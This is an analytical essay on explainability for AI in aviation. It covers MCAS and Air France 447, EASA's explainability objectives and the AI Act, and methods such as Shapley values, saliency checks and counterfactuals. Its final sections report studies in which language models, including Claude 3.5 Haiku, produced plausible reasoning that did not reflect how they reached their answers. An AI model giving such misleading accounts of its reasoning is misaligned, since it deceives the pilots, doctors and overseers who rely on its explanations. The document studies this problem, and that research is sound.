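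Boeing argued that the angle-of-attack disagree alert gave only supplementary information and that its checklist required no action from the crew. The alert would not have explained to the Lion Air pilots why their trim kept moving, since nobody had told them about MCAS. But it would have shown them that the angle-of-attack readings disagreed, and KNKT found that its absence also made it harder for maintenance staff to find the faulty sensor after the previous flight.

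The Airbus needed different display changes. BEA recommended that regulators consider a dedicated warning for when the computers detect a fault of this kind, and review whether a pilot should have to switch the flight director back on. It also wanted the flight director's bars to disappear or give suitable guidance during a stall warning.

The third failure was an assumption about pilots that Boeing made during certification. Following FAA guidance, it assumed that crews would respond correctly to an unwanted MCAS activation within three seconds and use trim to relieve the force on the control column. It therefore classed such an activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". With that classification, Boeing did not have to perform the most rigorous failure analyses and could rely on one sensor.

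The simulator tests behind the classification were much easier than the real event. Boeing moved the stabiliser but did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test crews did not face the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off. The tests also used a stabiliser movement of 0.6 degrees, but Boeing later raised the limit at low speed to 2.5 degrees. On the accident flight, the captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, but took about ten seconds to use the trim switches the first time and eight the second. He reacted quickly enough, but to the force on the column, as most pilots probably would, and he had no means of recognising that MCAS had activated.

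Better documentation might shorten such delays, but it would not make the assumption safe. Manufacturers can test that assumption on ordinary crews facing the full set of alarms, or change the design so that less depends on the crew. Boeing changed the design after the accidents. The revised MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the column.

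### Mode confusion and CS 25.1302

Air France 447's flight director is the kind of system that can cause mode confusion, in which an operator is wrong about which mode the automation is in. Researchers had described the problem well before 2009. Earl Wiener, who studied the crews of newly automated airliners in the 1980s, reported that pilots often asked what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods found that experienced pilots handled routine tasks well but did not fully understand how modes behaved in unusual situations. Pilots were especially likely to miss mode changes they had not commanded.

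In 1996 an FAA team raised similar concerns about pilots' understanding of automation, and its work led to a design rule. EASA adopted the European version, CS 25.1302, in 2007. It covers equipment that the crew of a large aeroplane uses on the flight deck, and the manufacturer has to show that qualified, trained pilots can do their tasks safely with it. The rule makes three main demands:

- Information: pilots must have the controls and information they need for their tasks, in a clear and unambiguous form, and accessible in a way that suits the urgency of the task.
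- System behaviour: behaviour that matters to the operation must be predictable and unambiguous, and pilots must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task.
- Error management: as far as practicable, the equipment must let pilots manage the kinds of errors that can reasonably be expected of them, for instance by detecting and correcting them.

The last requirement assumes that pilots act in good faith. It does not cover skill errors in manual flying, so it would not have addressed the clumsy handling on Air France 447. But guidance bars that disappear and return on their own in a different mode would be hard to defend as predictable and unambiguous.

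The rule came too late for the A330, which regulators certified in the 1990s. The United States adopted its own version in 2013, in the amendment right after the one that KNKT gives as the certification basis for the 737 MAX's significant changes. Even if the rule had applied to the MAX, Boeing might have argued that it did not cover MCAS, because it concerns equipment intended for the crew's use and Boeing regarded MCAS as a background function. That argument seems weak because pilots must counteract MCAS when it fails, but the reach of such a rule depends heavily on who counts as a system's user.

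### The gap in air traffic control

Design rules protect air traffic controllers less than airline pilots. A company that builds a conflict-warning display for an airliner cockpit must show that trained pilots can interpret it, but EASA reports that no general human-factors requirement governs the design of air traffic management equipment. EU law does require air traffic service providers to assess the safety of changes to their systems, including the effects on people and procedures. The assessment therefore falls to the controller's employer, usually after someone else has designed the display.

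On the night of the Air France accident, the control centre in Dakar was also using a new automated system, Eurocat, that was still under evaluation. Not all the controllers on duty had been trained on it, and it had no user guidelines. BEA found that this ambiguous use of the system encouraged a picture of the flight in the control centre that had no connection with its real position. This did not cause the accident, but it contributed to the delay in sending the first emergency message, which went out about six hours after the aircraft should have made contact. A design rule could have required the display to distinguish estimated positions from reported ones, but controllers would still have needed training.

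### What carries over to learned systems

An engineer could have given pilots a single page explaining what conditions started MCAS, how far it moved the stabiliser and when it would start again, but nobody can do this for a trained model. EASA's guidance on machine learning lists the limits of human comprehension among the main challenges, citing the complexity of the models and the role of chance in producing them. For example, if a neural network helps pilots to land by finding the runway in camera images, its developer can document the training data, the measured error rate and the conditions in which it works. But this would not give pilots a set of rules for predicting how the network will respond to the next image.

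The contrast has limits, because the Airbus's flight director followed written rules and could still mislead a crew under stress. Pilots need to understand only the parts of a system's logic that affect what they have to do. A manual can still include a warning that the landing aid tends to fail in low sun, just as the electricity dispatcher's could include one about windy evenings. EASA's explainability objectives for AI are partly an attempt to provide information during operation that a manual cannot.

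The lessons about displays carry over better. A system that has shut off because of bad data should not resume unnoticed, whether or not it uses machine learning. Designers can also compare the images from two cameras, much as Boeing meant to compare the readings from two angle-of-attack sensors. This would reveal a faulty camera but not a model that misreads a good image. Comparing the model with a second one might reveal that error, unless the second had learned from the same examples and made the same mistake.

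Limits on what a system may do also apply to AI, and engineers can specify them fully even when they cannot fully specify the model inside. Conventional software could cap how far a learned component moves a control surface, as the revised MCAS does. This works only for systems that act. The controller's software in the earlier example only advises a turn, so there is no movement to cap, and safety depends heavily on her refusing the advice when it is wrong. Certifying such a tool on that basis means making the same kind of assumption that Boeing made about pilots. Testing that assumption would require ordinary controllers, the radio calls and alarms of a busy shift, and wrong advice that arrives without notice. BEA criticised simulator training in which crews knew which failure was coming, because it left out the effect of surprise. A test of the controller's software would have the same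 flaw if the participants knew they were there to catch its mistakes.

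## What would aviation rules make an AI system explain to pilots and controllers?

European aviation does not yet have its own version of Article 13 of the AI Act, although detailed drafts exist. Article 2(2) keeps most of the Act out of aviation, so the Act's transparency duties can arrive only through aviation law. When the European Commission writes detailed aviation rules on AI systems that serve as safety components, Article 108 requires it to "take into account" the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act (Articles 8 to 15).

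The words "take into account" let the Commission adapt these duties to cockpits and control rooms. Until it does, an airline cannot use Article 13 to demand anything from an aircraft manufacturer. The instruction also leaves out Article 26, which is in the next section of the Act, so the duty to train crews to use an AI system has to come from aviation law.

EASA drafts these rules and has been developing its ideas since 2021 in successive issues of a Concept Paper on AI. Issue 02, from March 2024, was still the latest final edition in September 2026. It contains numbered objectives for the "applicant", usually the manufacturer seeking approval, and for many of them it describes how EASA expects the applicant to comply.

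The Concept Paper is guidance, but EASA can make its objectives binding on a particular product. In *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for smaller aeroplanes, EASA asks manufacturers that embed a neural network to meet every applicable objective of Issue 01. One reason it gave was that the existing design rules did not adequately cover explainability. However, Issue 01 covered only systems that assist people, and the special condition does not mention the later objectives.

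### More authority, more explanation

The amount of explanation that EASA expects depends on how a system and a person share the work. In Issue 02, EASA sorts AI systems into six levels:

| Level | EASA's example | What the explanation is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | A display that detects visible traffic better | Nothing new: existing display guidance is enough |
| 1B, assistance | An assistant that proposes a diversion airport | Helping the crew decide |
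| 2A, cooperation | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for an approach | Letting the crew follow what the system does for them |
| 2B, collaboration | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with one pilot | Letting pilot and system settle a plan together |
| 3A, more autonomous | One person on the ground managing several drones | Letting that person override a decision when necessary |
| 3B, fully autonomous | A flight with no human operator | None during operation |

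EASA reasons that as people hand over more decisions, they lose track of the logic behind them. The controller's software in the earlier example belongs at Level 1B because she issues the turn herself. If the software sent instructions to the aircraft while she supervised it, it would move to Level 2.

The exemption for Level 1A is the weakest part of this scheme. One of EASA's examples is an AI-enhanced tool that predicts an aircraft's climb when a controller checks whether an intermediate flight level is free. Her job stays the same, so EASA sees no need for new explanations. But the new tool might misjudge climbs that the old one predicted correctly, and nothing would prompt her to check its predictions. The AI level reflects how much her work changes, but a tool can be far harder to understand than the one it replaced even if her work stays the same.

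CS 25.1302 partly fills this gap for the cockpit. Air traffic control has no equivalent design rule, so EASA refers suppliers in that field to existing material, such as SESAR's process for assessing human performance.

### A diversion in cruise

From Level 1B upwards, manufacturers must address objectives EXP-10 to EXP-19. The diversion assistant is a good test of these objectives, and similar products are already in development. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes FOR-DEC AI, a system from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Kairós says it designed the reasoning to be traceable and that the pilot still makes the decisions.

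Suppose snow closes an airliner's destination while it is in cruise. The AI assistant proposes an airport 40 minutes away, although another is 25 minutes away. The crew have plenty of fuel and no other problems.

Under EXP-10, the manufacturer has to describe what explanation, if any, the crew needs for each output that matters to their task. The flying time needs almost no explanation because the crew can compare it with the flight computer's figure, but they need a reason for the choice of the farther airport.

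EXP-11 requires explanations to be clear and unambiguous, so a correct figure can fail it if the label is ambiguous. For example, "FUEL 2.1" on a screen could mean 2.1 tonnes in the tanks on landing, or 2.1 tonnes above the reserve that the crew must keep. If the reserve is 1.1 tonnes and the aircraft burns 40 kilograms a minute, the crew has 25 minutes to spare under the first meaning and more than 50 under the second.

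EXP-12 comes closest to the idea of appropriate reliance. An explanation is relevant if the person receiving it can use it to assess whether the decision is appropriate. EASA suggests six kinds of content, which for the diversion could be:

- the goal, such as the safest landing or the least disruption to the airline's schedule;
- the assumptions and context of the training, such as whether the examples included snow-covered runways;
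- the system's usual way of reasoning, either as steps or as the weight given to each factor;
- the circumstances it took into account, such as a strong crosswind at the nearer airport;
- any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk;
- the sources of its data, such as a weather report that is 50 minutes old.

EASA offers this list as an example, and some items are more useful than others. The crosswind and the age of the weather report probably help most, because the crew can ask for a new report and find that the wind has dropped. The weights are much harder to use, because a pilot who reads that runway length counted for 0.4 and wind for 0.3 cannot tell whether those are good weights.

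EXP-13 calls for a level of abstraction, by which EASA means the amount of detail, that suits the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system. The crew needs enough detail to understand the proposal, but too much takes effort to absorb. Users should be able to adjust the detail where the system allows it (EXP-14), and to ask for an explanation or for more of one (EXP-16). In cruise these objectives work well together, because the assistant can show a short reason and let the crew open the rest.

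It would be better to base the amount of detail in an explanation on how hard the system's proposal is to verify and how much harm a mistake could do than on how much the user trusts the system. EASA observes that people who trust a system may accept a shorter explanation, while sceptics may want more before they accept its decision. But a pilot who trusts the assistant too much is the most likely to miss its mistakes, so a manufacturer that shortened explanations for trusting users would take information away from the people who most need a reason to check. Elsewhere in the Concept Paper, EASA recognises that a good explanation can lower trust, for instance by warning of a malfunction.

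EXP-15 requires the manufacturer to decide when explanations become available. If a decision or action affects how the crew conduct the flight, EASA wants them to be informed beforehand. It gives the example of a system that can lower the landing gear. The crew should know before this happens, because the gear changes the aircraft's performance and lowering it without warning could startle them. The same reasoning applies to a diversion, which changes the route, the fuel plan and the landing.

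Under EXP-17, the manufacturer must ensure that the explanation is valid. This may be the most important objective, yet EASA gives it a single sentence and suggests no means of compliance. Suppose the assistant says it rejected the nearer airport because of the crosswind, when it actually did so because few flights in its training data had landed there. The crosswind is real and might justify the choice, but it was not the cause. EASA does not make clear whether such an explanation would be valid. This matters because the crew would wrongly expect the assistant to change its proposal if the wind dropped.

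*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), on AI agents in a simulation of UK en route airspace, offers one way to meet EXP-17. Trainee controllers must show that they can plan, and the framework requires the same of the agents, using strips that display their plans for people to assess. It treats the validity of the explanations as a natural result of this assessment. Experienced assessors could catch a plan that makes no operational sense, but they would have more difficulty catching a sensible explanation unrelated to how the agent chose its plan.

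The last two objectives concern the limits of the system. EXP-19 requires information about unsafe operating conditions to reach the crew in time for them to act. EXP-18 requires the crew's training and instructions to include procedures for when the system detects that it has left its operational design domain or that its confidence is lower than it should be. A message such as "snow depth outside tested range" is useful only if the crew know whether to discard the proposal or check the runway length themselves.

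### The same assistant in an emergency

Suppose smoke appears in the cabin during the same flight. Both pilots put on oxygen masks. One flies while the other works through a checklist and talks to air traffic control. The assistant proposes an airport 14 minutes away instead of one 11 minutes away. Three minutes could matter a great deal in a fire, so the crew have more reason than before to question the proposal, but far less time to do so.

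Here EXP-12 and EXP-15 conflict. The crew need an explanation to assess the proposal, but EASA's guidance on timing gives a time-critical situation as an example of when a real-time explanation would bring "no need or benefit". This makes sense for a system that has already acted and that nobody could have stopped in time, but not for a Level 1B assistant, because the pilots still have to make the decision and an explanation after landing cannot help them. Under EASA's guidance on detail, people in time-critical situations require concise explanations, which seems the better rule for an assistant.

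A concise explanation has to omit almost everything on EASA's list. The crew's obvious question is why the assistant rejected the nearer airport. "Nearest runway closed" answers it, and they can confirm it with one radio call. "Best overall score" is just as short but gives them nothing to check. The manufacturer therefore has to decide during design which facts would change a crew's mind in each kind of emergency. A general instruction to shorten the text would not ensure that the explanation includes those facts.

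The freedom to adjust detail also creates problems. EASA describes three ways to set the level of detail: the designer sets a default, the users choose a setting in advance, or the system adapts to the situation within limits fixed in the design. Automatic adaptation saves pilots from changing settings during an emergency, but it also removes lines from the display just as the emergency begins. A pilot who normally sees a crosswind figure might assume from its absence that there is no crosswind. The flight director on Air France 447 is an example of how easily a crew can misread a display that changes without their command. If the assistant hides information automatically, it should indicate that it has done so.

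Letting each pilot choose the length of the AI system's explanations has a drawback in a cockpit with two pilots. EASA considers it fundamental that both use the same sources of data. If the captain has chosen short explanations and the first officer long ones, only the first officer may see that the weather report behind a suggested diversion is 50 minutes old. The two might then disagree about the diversion without realising that they had read different reasons for it.

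EXP-19 is hardest to satisfy in an emergency because emergencies are rare, and a system trained on ordinary flights may have few examples of them. A warning that the assistant has left its tested range would be accurate, but crews would receive it alongside other alarms. The procedure that EXP-18 requires is also difficult to write. If crews must discard the proposal after such a warning, they will lose the assistant's help in some of the situations where they most want it. If they may use the proposal "with caution", they still won't know much about what to do differently. A more useful procedure would name one or two checks, such as runway length and current wind, that are enough to accept or reject the airport.

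### Understanding gained in training

EASA uses "latent explainability" for the understanding that pilots gain in training and later use to interpret what a system does. Suppose the crew learned in the simulator that the assistant never proposes a runway shorter than the aircraft needs with its current weight and brakes. If smoke appears and the assistant proposes the farther airport, they can guess why almost immediately, without an explanation on the screen.

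Latent explainability therefore eases some of the conflict between relevance and timing. It also gives manufacturers a reason to make systems predictable enough for people to learn. Knowing a simple rule that the assistant always follows may help a crew under stress more than a detailed account of each decision, but the Lion Air pilots had no such knowledge of MCAS.

The weakness of the approach EASA describes is that users have to work out the system's reason themselves, and nothing in the cockpit alerts them if they get it wrong. For example, the assistant might reject the nearer runway because of an outdated closure notice, even though the runway is long enough. A crew who assume the runway is too short will then accept the bad advice with more confidence than a crew who have no explanation for it. Training that helps pilots understand a system can also lead them to explain away its mistakes.

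Airlines can make this worse by customising the software. Suppose an airline sets the assistant to favour airports where the airline has maintenance staff. Unless pilots know about the setting, they can't discount it in a fire and may mistake a commercial preference for a safety judgement. EASA says only that information about such customisation "could" be provided to users before operation. Requiring airlines to provide it would add very little work, since they choose the settings and already train their crews.

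Latent explainability also bears on the dispute over whether a good manual satisfies Article 13. EASA counts training as part of the explanation, but not as a complete substitute. Its objectives still cover each relevant output, and EXP-16 provides for explanations on request. A manufacturer could conclude under EXP-10 that some outputs need no explanation, but it would have to decide this for each output separately. EASA's approach goes further than the most plausible reading of Article 13.

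### From guidance to rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first draft of AI rules. EASA describes the draft as detailed specifications responding to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. The specifications support the aviation domains that Article 108 identifies, and EASA wants a framework it could later extend to other domains.

The specifications are numbered differently from the Concept Paper and carry the prefix DS.AI, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a site for drone users. Operational explainability is in DS.AI.170, on human-centred design, along with shared situational awareness, task division and error management. In the 2022 special condition, explainability was one of the four main parts of EASA's framework. Placing it under human-centred design makes sense for pilots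 and controllers, because an explanation that is clear on its own can still be useless on a crowded display. But this placement could also make a poor explanation easier to overlook if the rest of the display is good.

The draft covers Levels 1 and 2. 120magl reports that the draft excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in service, and high-impact systems that combine different AI techniques. Whether the diversion assistant falls within these limits may depend on what its manufacturer assumes about pilots. Bad diversion advice could destroy an aircraft if the crew followed it, but the failure looks much less severe if the manufacturer assumes that the crew will notice and reject the advice.

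Boeing made the same kind of assumption about MCAS. EASA (2026) seems aware of the danger. Its paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and adds that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

The ban on learning in service should help people understand these systems. EASA explains in *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, that developers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled and documented change. What pilots learn about the assistant therefore stays accurate until a known date, and the airline can update their training along with the software. If the system kept learning in service, their knowledge could become outdated without anyone noticing.

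EASA (2026) published proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge. It also adds guidance for Level 3 and creates a Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information without any direct contact with the user or link to a decision.

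Level 3 changes what the system has to explain. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes "remote oversight", in which a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. Because this person has not been following the flight, the alert would have to convey where the aircraft is, what has gone wrong and what the system has already tried, all of which a pilot on board would probably know. Under "delegated oversight", an independent system supervises instead of a person. EASA intends both arrangements to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for human oversight. That is hard to argue for delegated oversight, because Article 14 refers to natural persons who can interpret the output, and here nobody would be reading it in real time.

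None of this 2025 and 2026 material is binding yet. Comments on the NPA closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will connect the general specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026, according to 120magl, but had not published it by September. EASA lists the regulations on aircrew, controllers' licences and air traffic management among those affected. Latent explainability depends on what pilots and controllers must learn, so the second proposal may matter as much to them as the first.

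Most early systems will probably be assistants. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035. If that is right, Level 1B systems will be the main test of these objectives for years, even though much of the drafting now focuses on more autonomous systems.

### The American approach and the joint standard

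The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It sets out principles and planned work but has no counterpart to the ten EASA objectives on explanation. The two agencies agree on a gradual approach and on treating a model that is fixed before use differently from one that keeps learning. A manufacturer selling the diversion assistant in both the US and Europe would find much more detail in the European documents about what to show the crew.

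The FAA and EASA also describe AI differently. The FAA advises against personifying AI and prefers to treat it as a tool, so that responsibility stays clearly with people. EASA writes of AI "teammates" that negotiate with a pilot, although it too avoids some human terms, giving a system a "situation representation" rather than the situation awareness a pilot has. This wording could affect design. A crew using a tool mainly needs to know its limits and check its results, but designers of a teammate may be tempted to give it a conversational manner that makes its reasons sound better founded than they are.

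Manufacturers also look to industry standards. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists among EASA's partners a joint working group, which the American body SAE calls G-34 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls WG-114. The group's project, ARP6983/ED-324, is a process standard for developing and approving aviation products that contain AI. It mainly covers engineering evidence, such as how developers manage training data and verify a model. This evidence could help show that the diversion assistant performs as intended, but it would not determine which reason the crew should see when smoke fills the cabin.

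### What pilots want and what it would cost

Pilots' associations want stricter limits than EASA proposes. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-making authority, and cautioned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. Level 2 gives systems that authority, since they can carry out decisions automatically under supervision. *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026) reports that the ECA has also issued a joint position paper with the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, and calls the paper uncompromising.

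The ECA also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for these uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Its case is strong where pilots are responsible, because a captain who must answer for a diversion should not have to rely on a proposal that nobody can explain. The ECA adds that AI systems may stop giving answers at the edge of their operational design domain, or invent solutions without disclosing it, the danger that EXP-19 addresses.

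Taken literally, however, this position would exclude most neural networks, including ones that do a narrow task well. A camera system that finds the runway might prevent accidents even if no one can trace each detection through the network. EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of such a system, and aims to keep the uncertainty within declared limits. That seems reasonable where pilots can check the result by looking out of the window. The ECA's demand for traceable reasoning is much more convincing for the diversion assistant, which weighs many facts that the crew cannot see at once.

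The main drawback of these requirements is cost. 120magl includes initial compliance costs and the immaturity of methods for assuring AI among the challenges of the new framework. The explanation objectives could be expensive because several apply to each relevant output. An assistant with twenty such outputs needs twenty assessments under EXP-10, and every explanation it offers has to be valid under EXP-17. After retraining the model, the manufacturer may have to repeat much of the validation, because the same proposal could now have a different cause.

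EASA says the effort should be proportionate to the risk and the degree of reliance on the system. It suggests, for example, that tools used by approved organisations may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. Proposed Issue 03 would also allow a one-level reduction in the required assurance level for a system that makes operations safer overall, except where failure could be most catastrophic. Manufacturers can also save money by removing outputs that crews do not need. An assistant that showed one airport, the main reason for choosing it and the age of its weather data would be cheaper to validate than one that showed twenty figures, and probably easier to use in an emergency.

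## Can an explanation show why the system produced its output?

In the earlier example, the diversion assistant displayed the crosswind as its reason for a choice that came from gaps in its training data. EASA's validity objective, EXP-17, does not specify how a manufacturer would detect such a mismatch. Researchers have developed several methods, and the results depend on how the system produces its explanations. If the model is simple enough, a person can read the reason directly from it. Otherwise a separate procedure has to generate the explanation, and someone has to test whether it matches what the model does.

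### Models that people can read

Suppose the manufacturer builds the assistant as a decision tree, which is a fixed series of questions. The tree discards any airport whose runway is too short, then any with a crosswind above 30 knots, and proposes the nearest one left. If the nearer airport reports a crosswind of 34 knots, the crew can see which test it failed and know that the advice will change if the crosswind falls to 30. This explanation is guaranteed to be faithful because it is a record of the calculation.

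Sheh and Monteath call such explanations introspective. They use "post-hoc rationalisation" for explanations produced by another system or by observing the model from outside. A rationalisation may match the model's decisions in every case someone has checked but not in others, and in general the only way to find out is to keep probing the model. They also distinguish explanations that identify which inputs mattered from those that show how the system used them. The tree provides both, but many common techniques identify only which inputs mattered.

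Readable models have limits. A tree with 400 branches is readable in principle but too large to follow in practice. The crosswind figure may come from a forecasting model that nobody can read, in which case the tree doesn't show how the deciding number was produced. Trees are also poorly suited to finding a runway in a camera image, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. A readable rule can still be wrong, but the crew could at least notice if, for example, the 30-knot limit was too strict for this aircraft.

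### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of cooperation fairly among the members of a group.

Suppose the assistant is now a model that nobody can read. It gives each airport a risk score from 0 to 1 and rejects any airport that scores above 0.6. The nearer airport has a strong crosswind (factor A) and snow on the runway (factor B). The attribution software runs the model with each combination:

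| Factors included | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Neither (the baseline) | 0.2 |
| Crosswind only | 0.5 |
| Snow only | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The crosswind's contribution depends on the order in which the software adds the factors. If the crosswind is added first, the score rises by 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5. If it is added after the snow, the score rises by 0.5, from 0.4 to 0.9. Its Shapley value is the average of these two rises, 0.4. The snow adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The two values add up to the total rise of 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9.

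The general formula for the value of factor i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of factors that excludes i, including the empty set. Here n is the total number of factors, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the factors in S. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orderings in which exactly the factors in S come before i, which is always one half when there are two factors. The second bracket is the change in the output when factor i is added to S.

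The arithmetic is exact, but the crew can't tell from it whether the advice is right. If the weather report is an hour old and the wind has since dropped, the crosswind still gets a value of 0.4. A badly trained model's Shapley values would also add up exactly. The crew also can't learn from the values what would happen if they refused the advice. For that, they would need to know how much runway the aircraft needs in this snow and what they would risk by flying on to the farther airport.

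The Shapley values don't even show directly how the model would respond to a change. If the wind dropped, the score would fall by 0.5, from 0.9 to 0.4, although the crosswind is credited with only 0.4. This is because 0.2 of the original rise occurs only when wind and snow are both present, and the Shapley method splits that part equally between them. At 0.4, the score would be below the threshold, so the assistant would stop rejecting the airport. Clearing the snow would have the same effect, because it would lower the score to 0.5. A pilot who saw only "crosswind 0.4, snow 0.3" could not work out that either change would be enough. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of SHAP, a widely used tool based on Shapley values. SHAP highlights the inputs that most influenced a prediction, but does not reveal what associations the model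 has learned.

Other attribution methods would divide the credit differently. One that removes each factor from the full case gives the crosswind 0.5 and the snow 0.4, while one that adds each factor to the baseline gives 0.3 and 0.2. All of these figures describe the same model correctly, but they measure slightly different things. With more factors, the methods can also differ on which one mattered most. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named this the "disagreement problem" in 2022, and found that practitioners often had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations.

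The credit given to each factor also depends on choices in the software that the operator never sees. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with a substitute, such as typical values from past flights, and a different substitute produces different credits. Twenty factors have more than a million combinations, so tools often estimate the credits from a sample of them.

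### Heat maps

For images, the attribution is usually a heat map, also called a saliency map, which is meant to colour the parts of the picture that most influenced the output. If a camera system detects a runway, a heat map might highlight the runway's edges. That is less reassuring than it looks, because the edges are the most striking feature of the image whether or not the model relied on them.

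*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, proposed two tests of whether a heat map depends on what the model has learned. The first replaces the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, with random numbers, either throughout the model or one layer at a time, and draws the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot have depended on what the model learned. The second compares the maps with those from a model trained on shuffled labels, which could not have learned the real task. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo's team observed that some techniques, including guided backpropagation, were independent of both the model's parameters and its training data.

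*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how far that result extends. Its experiments used images with more than one object and models trained so that the researchers knew which object determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps differed visibly from those for a random model. Whether a method passes the sanity check therefore depends on the task. The paper also concedes that the correct map is generally unknown.

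A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on a method's general reputation. It would have to run the tests on its own model and runway images, ideally including artificial images in which it controls which features identify the runway. Even a faithful heat map shows only where in the image the network found its evidence, so it could look the same whether the network had recognised the painted markings or a patch of tyre rubber on top of them. Heat maps are most useful when the location itself exposes a mistake, for instance when the map highlights a taxiway beside the runway.

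### "The advice would change if..."

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. For the diversion, it could be "the nearer airport would be acceptable if the crosswind fell below 30 knots". This suits the crew better than a list of how much each input contributed, because it gives them something to check. The manufacturer can also easily verify it by changing the wind figure and running the model again. Software can find counterfactuals the same way, by altering the input until the output changes, so each one it finds is true of the model, at least for that case.

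A language model can also write a counterfactual without running anything. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on tasks small enough to try every possible input. In one task, the models predicted heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, a total of 1,936 combinations. The researchers therefore knew exactly where each model's prediction changed.

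When asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that was true but far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always named a change that flipped its prediction, but in the heart disease task that change exceeded the smallest sufficient one by half the span of the data on average. A comparable explanation for pilots would be that the nearer airport would be acceptable with no wind, no snow and a much longer runway. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to name changes too small to flip the prediction. In an income prediction task, the share of counterfactuals that succeeded fell from 97% to 36%.

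The more dangerous explanations describe a change too small to alter the model's prediction. A doctor might read that the model would classify a patient as low-risk at a blood pressure of 125 when it would still predict high risk. Newer models have replaced the ones in this experiment and may do better, but a provider doesn't need to rely on that because software can test every counterfactual before anyone sees it.

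Even a true counterfactual describes only the model. A lower blood pressure reading might change the prediction, but this doesn't show that treating the patient's blood pressure would prevent the disease. An output also usually has more than one counterfactual. In the worked example, either less wind or less snow would have changed the assistant's advice, and a crew told only about the wind might not think to ask whether a snowplough was on its way.

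### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can write out their reasoning step by step, which researchers call a chain of thought. Nothing guarantees that the written steps produced the answer, even though they can look much like the record of a decision tree. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic traced the internal computation of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the researchers could tell from the trace, but not from the text, that the model had constructed plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given.

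Most researchers cannot look inside the models they study, so they change something and see whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Each model listed up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time in the question and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

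In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test with six other models and 150 questions. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, whose mother had taken lithium. GPT-4o-mini inferred DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and listed the facial features and the heart defect among its reasons. Deleting the heart defect changed its answer, but deleting the facial features did not. Only 23.3% of the concepts cited across all the models made a difference when removed.

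These percentages could be too high or too low, so they are weak evidence for both teams' conclusion that many of the stated reasons are rationalisations, though that conclusion may be true. If the face and the heart each point to the same diagnosis, removing one may change nothing even though the model used both. Many of a doctor's honest reasons would fail the same test. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on the steps' influence.

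Other answers change for reasons unrelated to the missing content. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that disrupting only the format of a model's reasoning alters its behaviour, so raw counts of changed answers overstate how much the model depends on that reasoning. To correct for this, it compared partial reasoning with neutral filler. Bolla and colleagues found that removing a cited concept changed wrong answers more often than right ones (39.8% against 21.2%), which they call the correctness paradox. They suspect that models reach right answers through shortcuts and rationalise them later. A simpler explanation may be that wrong answers are often unstable and change after any disruption. Their data fit this, because removals had less effect on questions that a model answered consistently.

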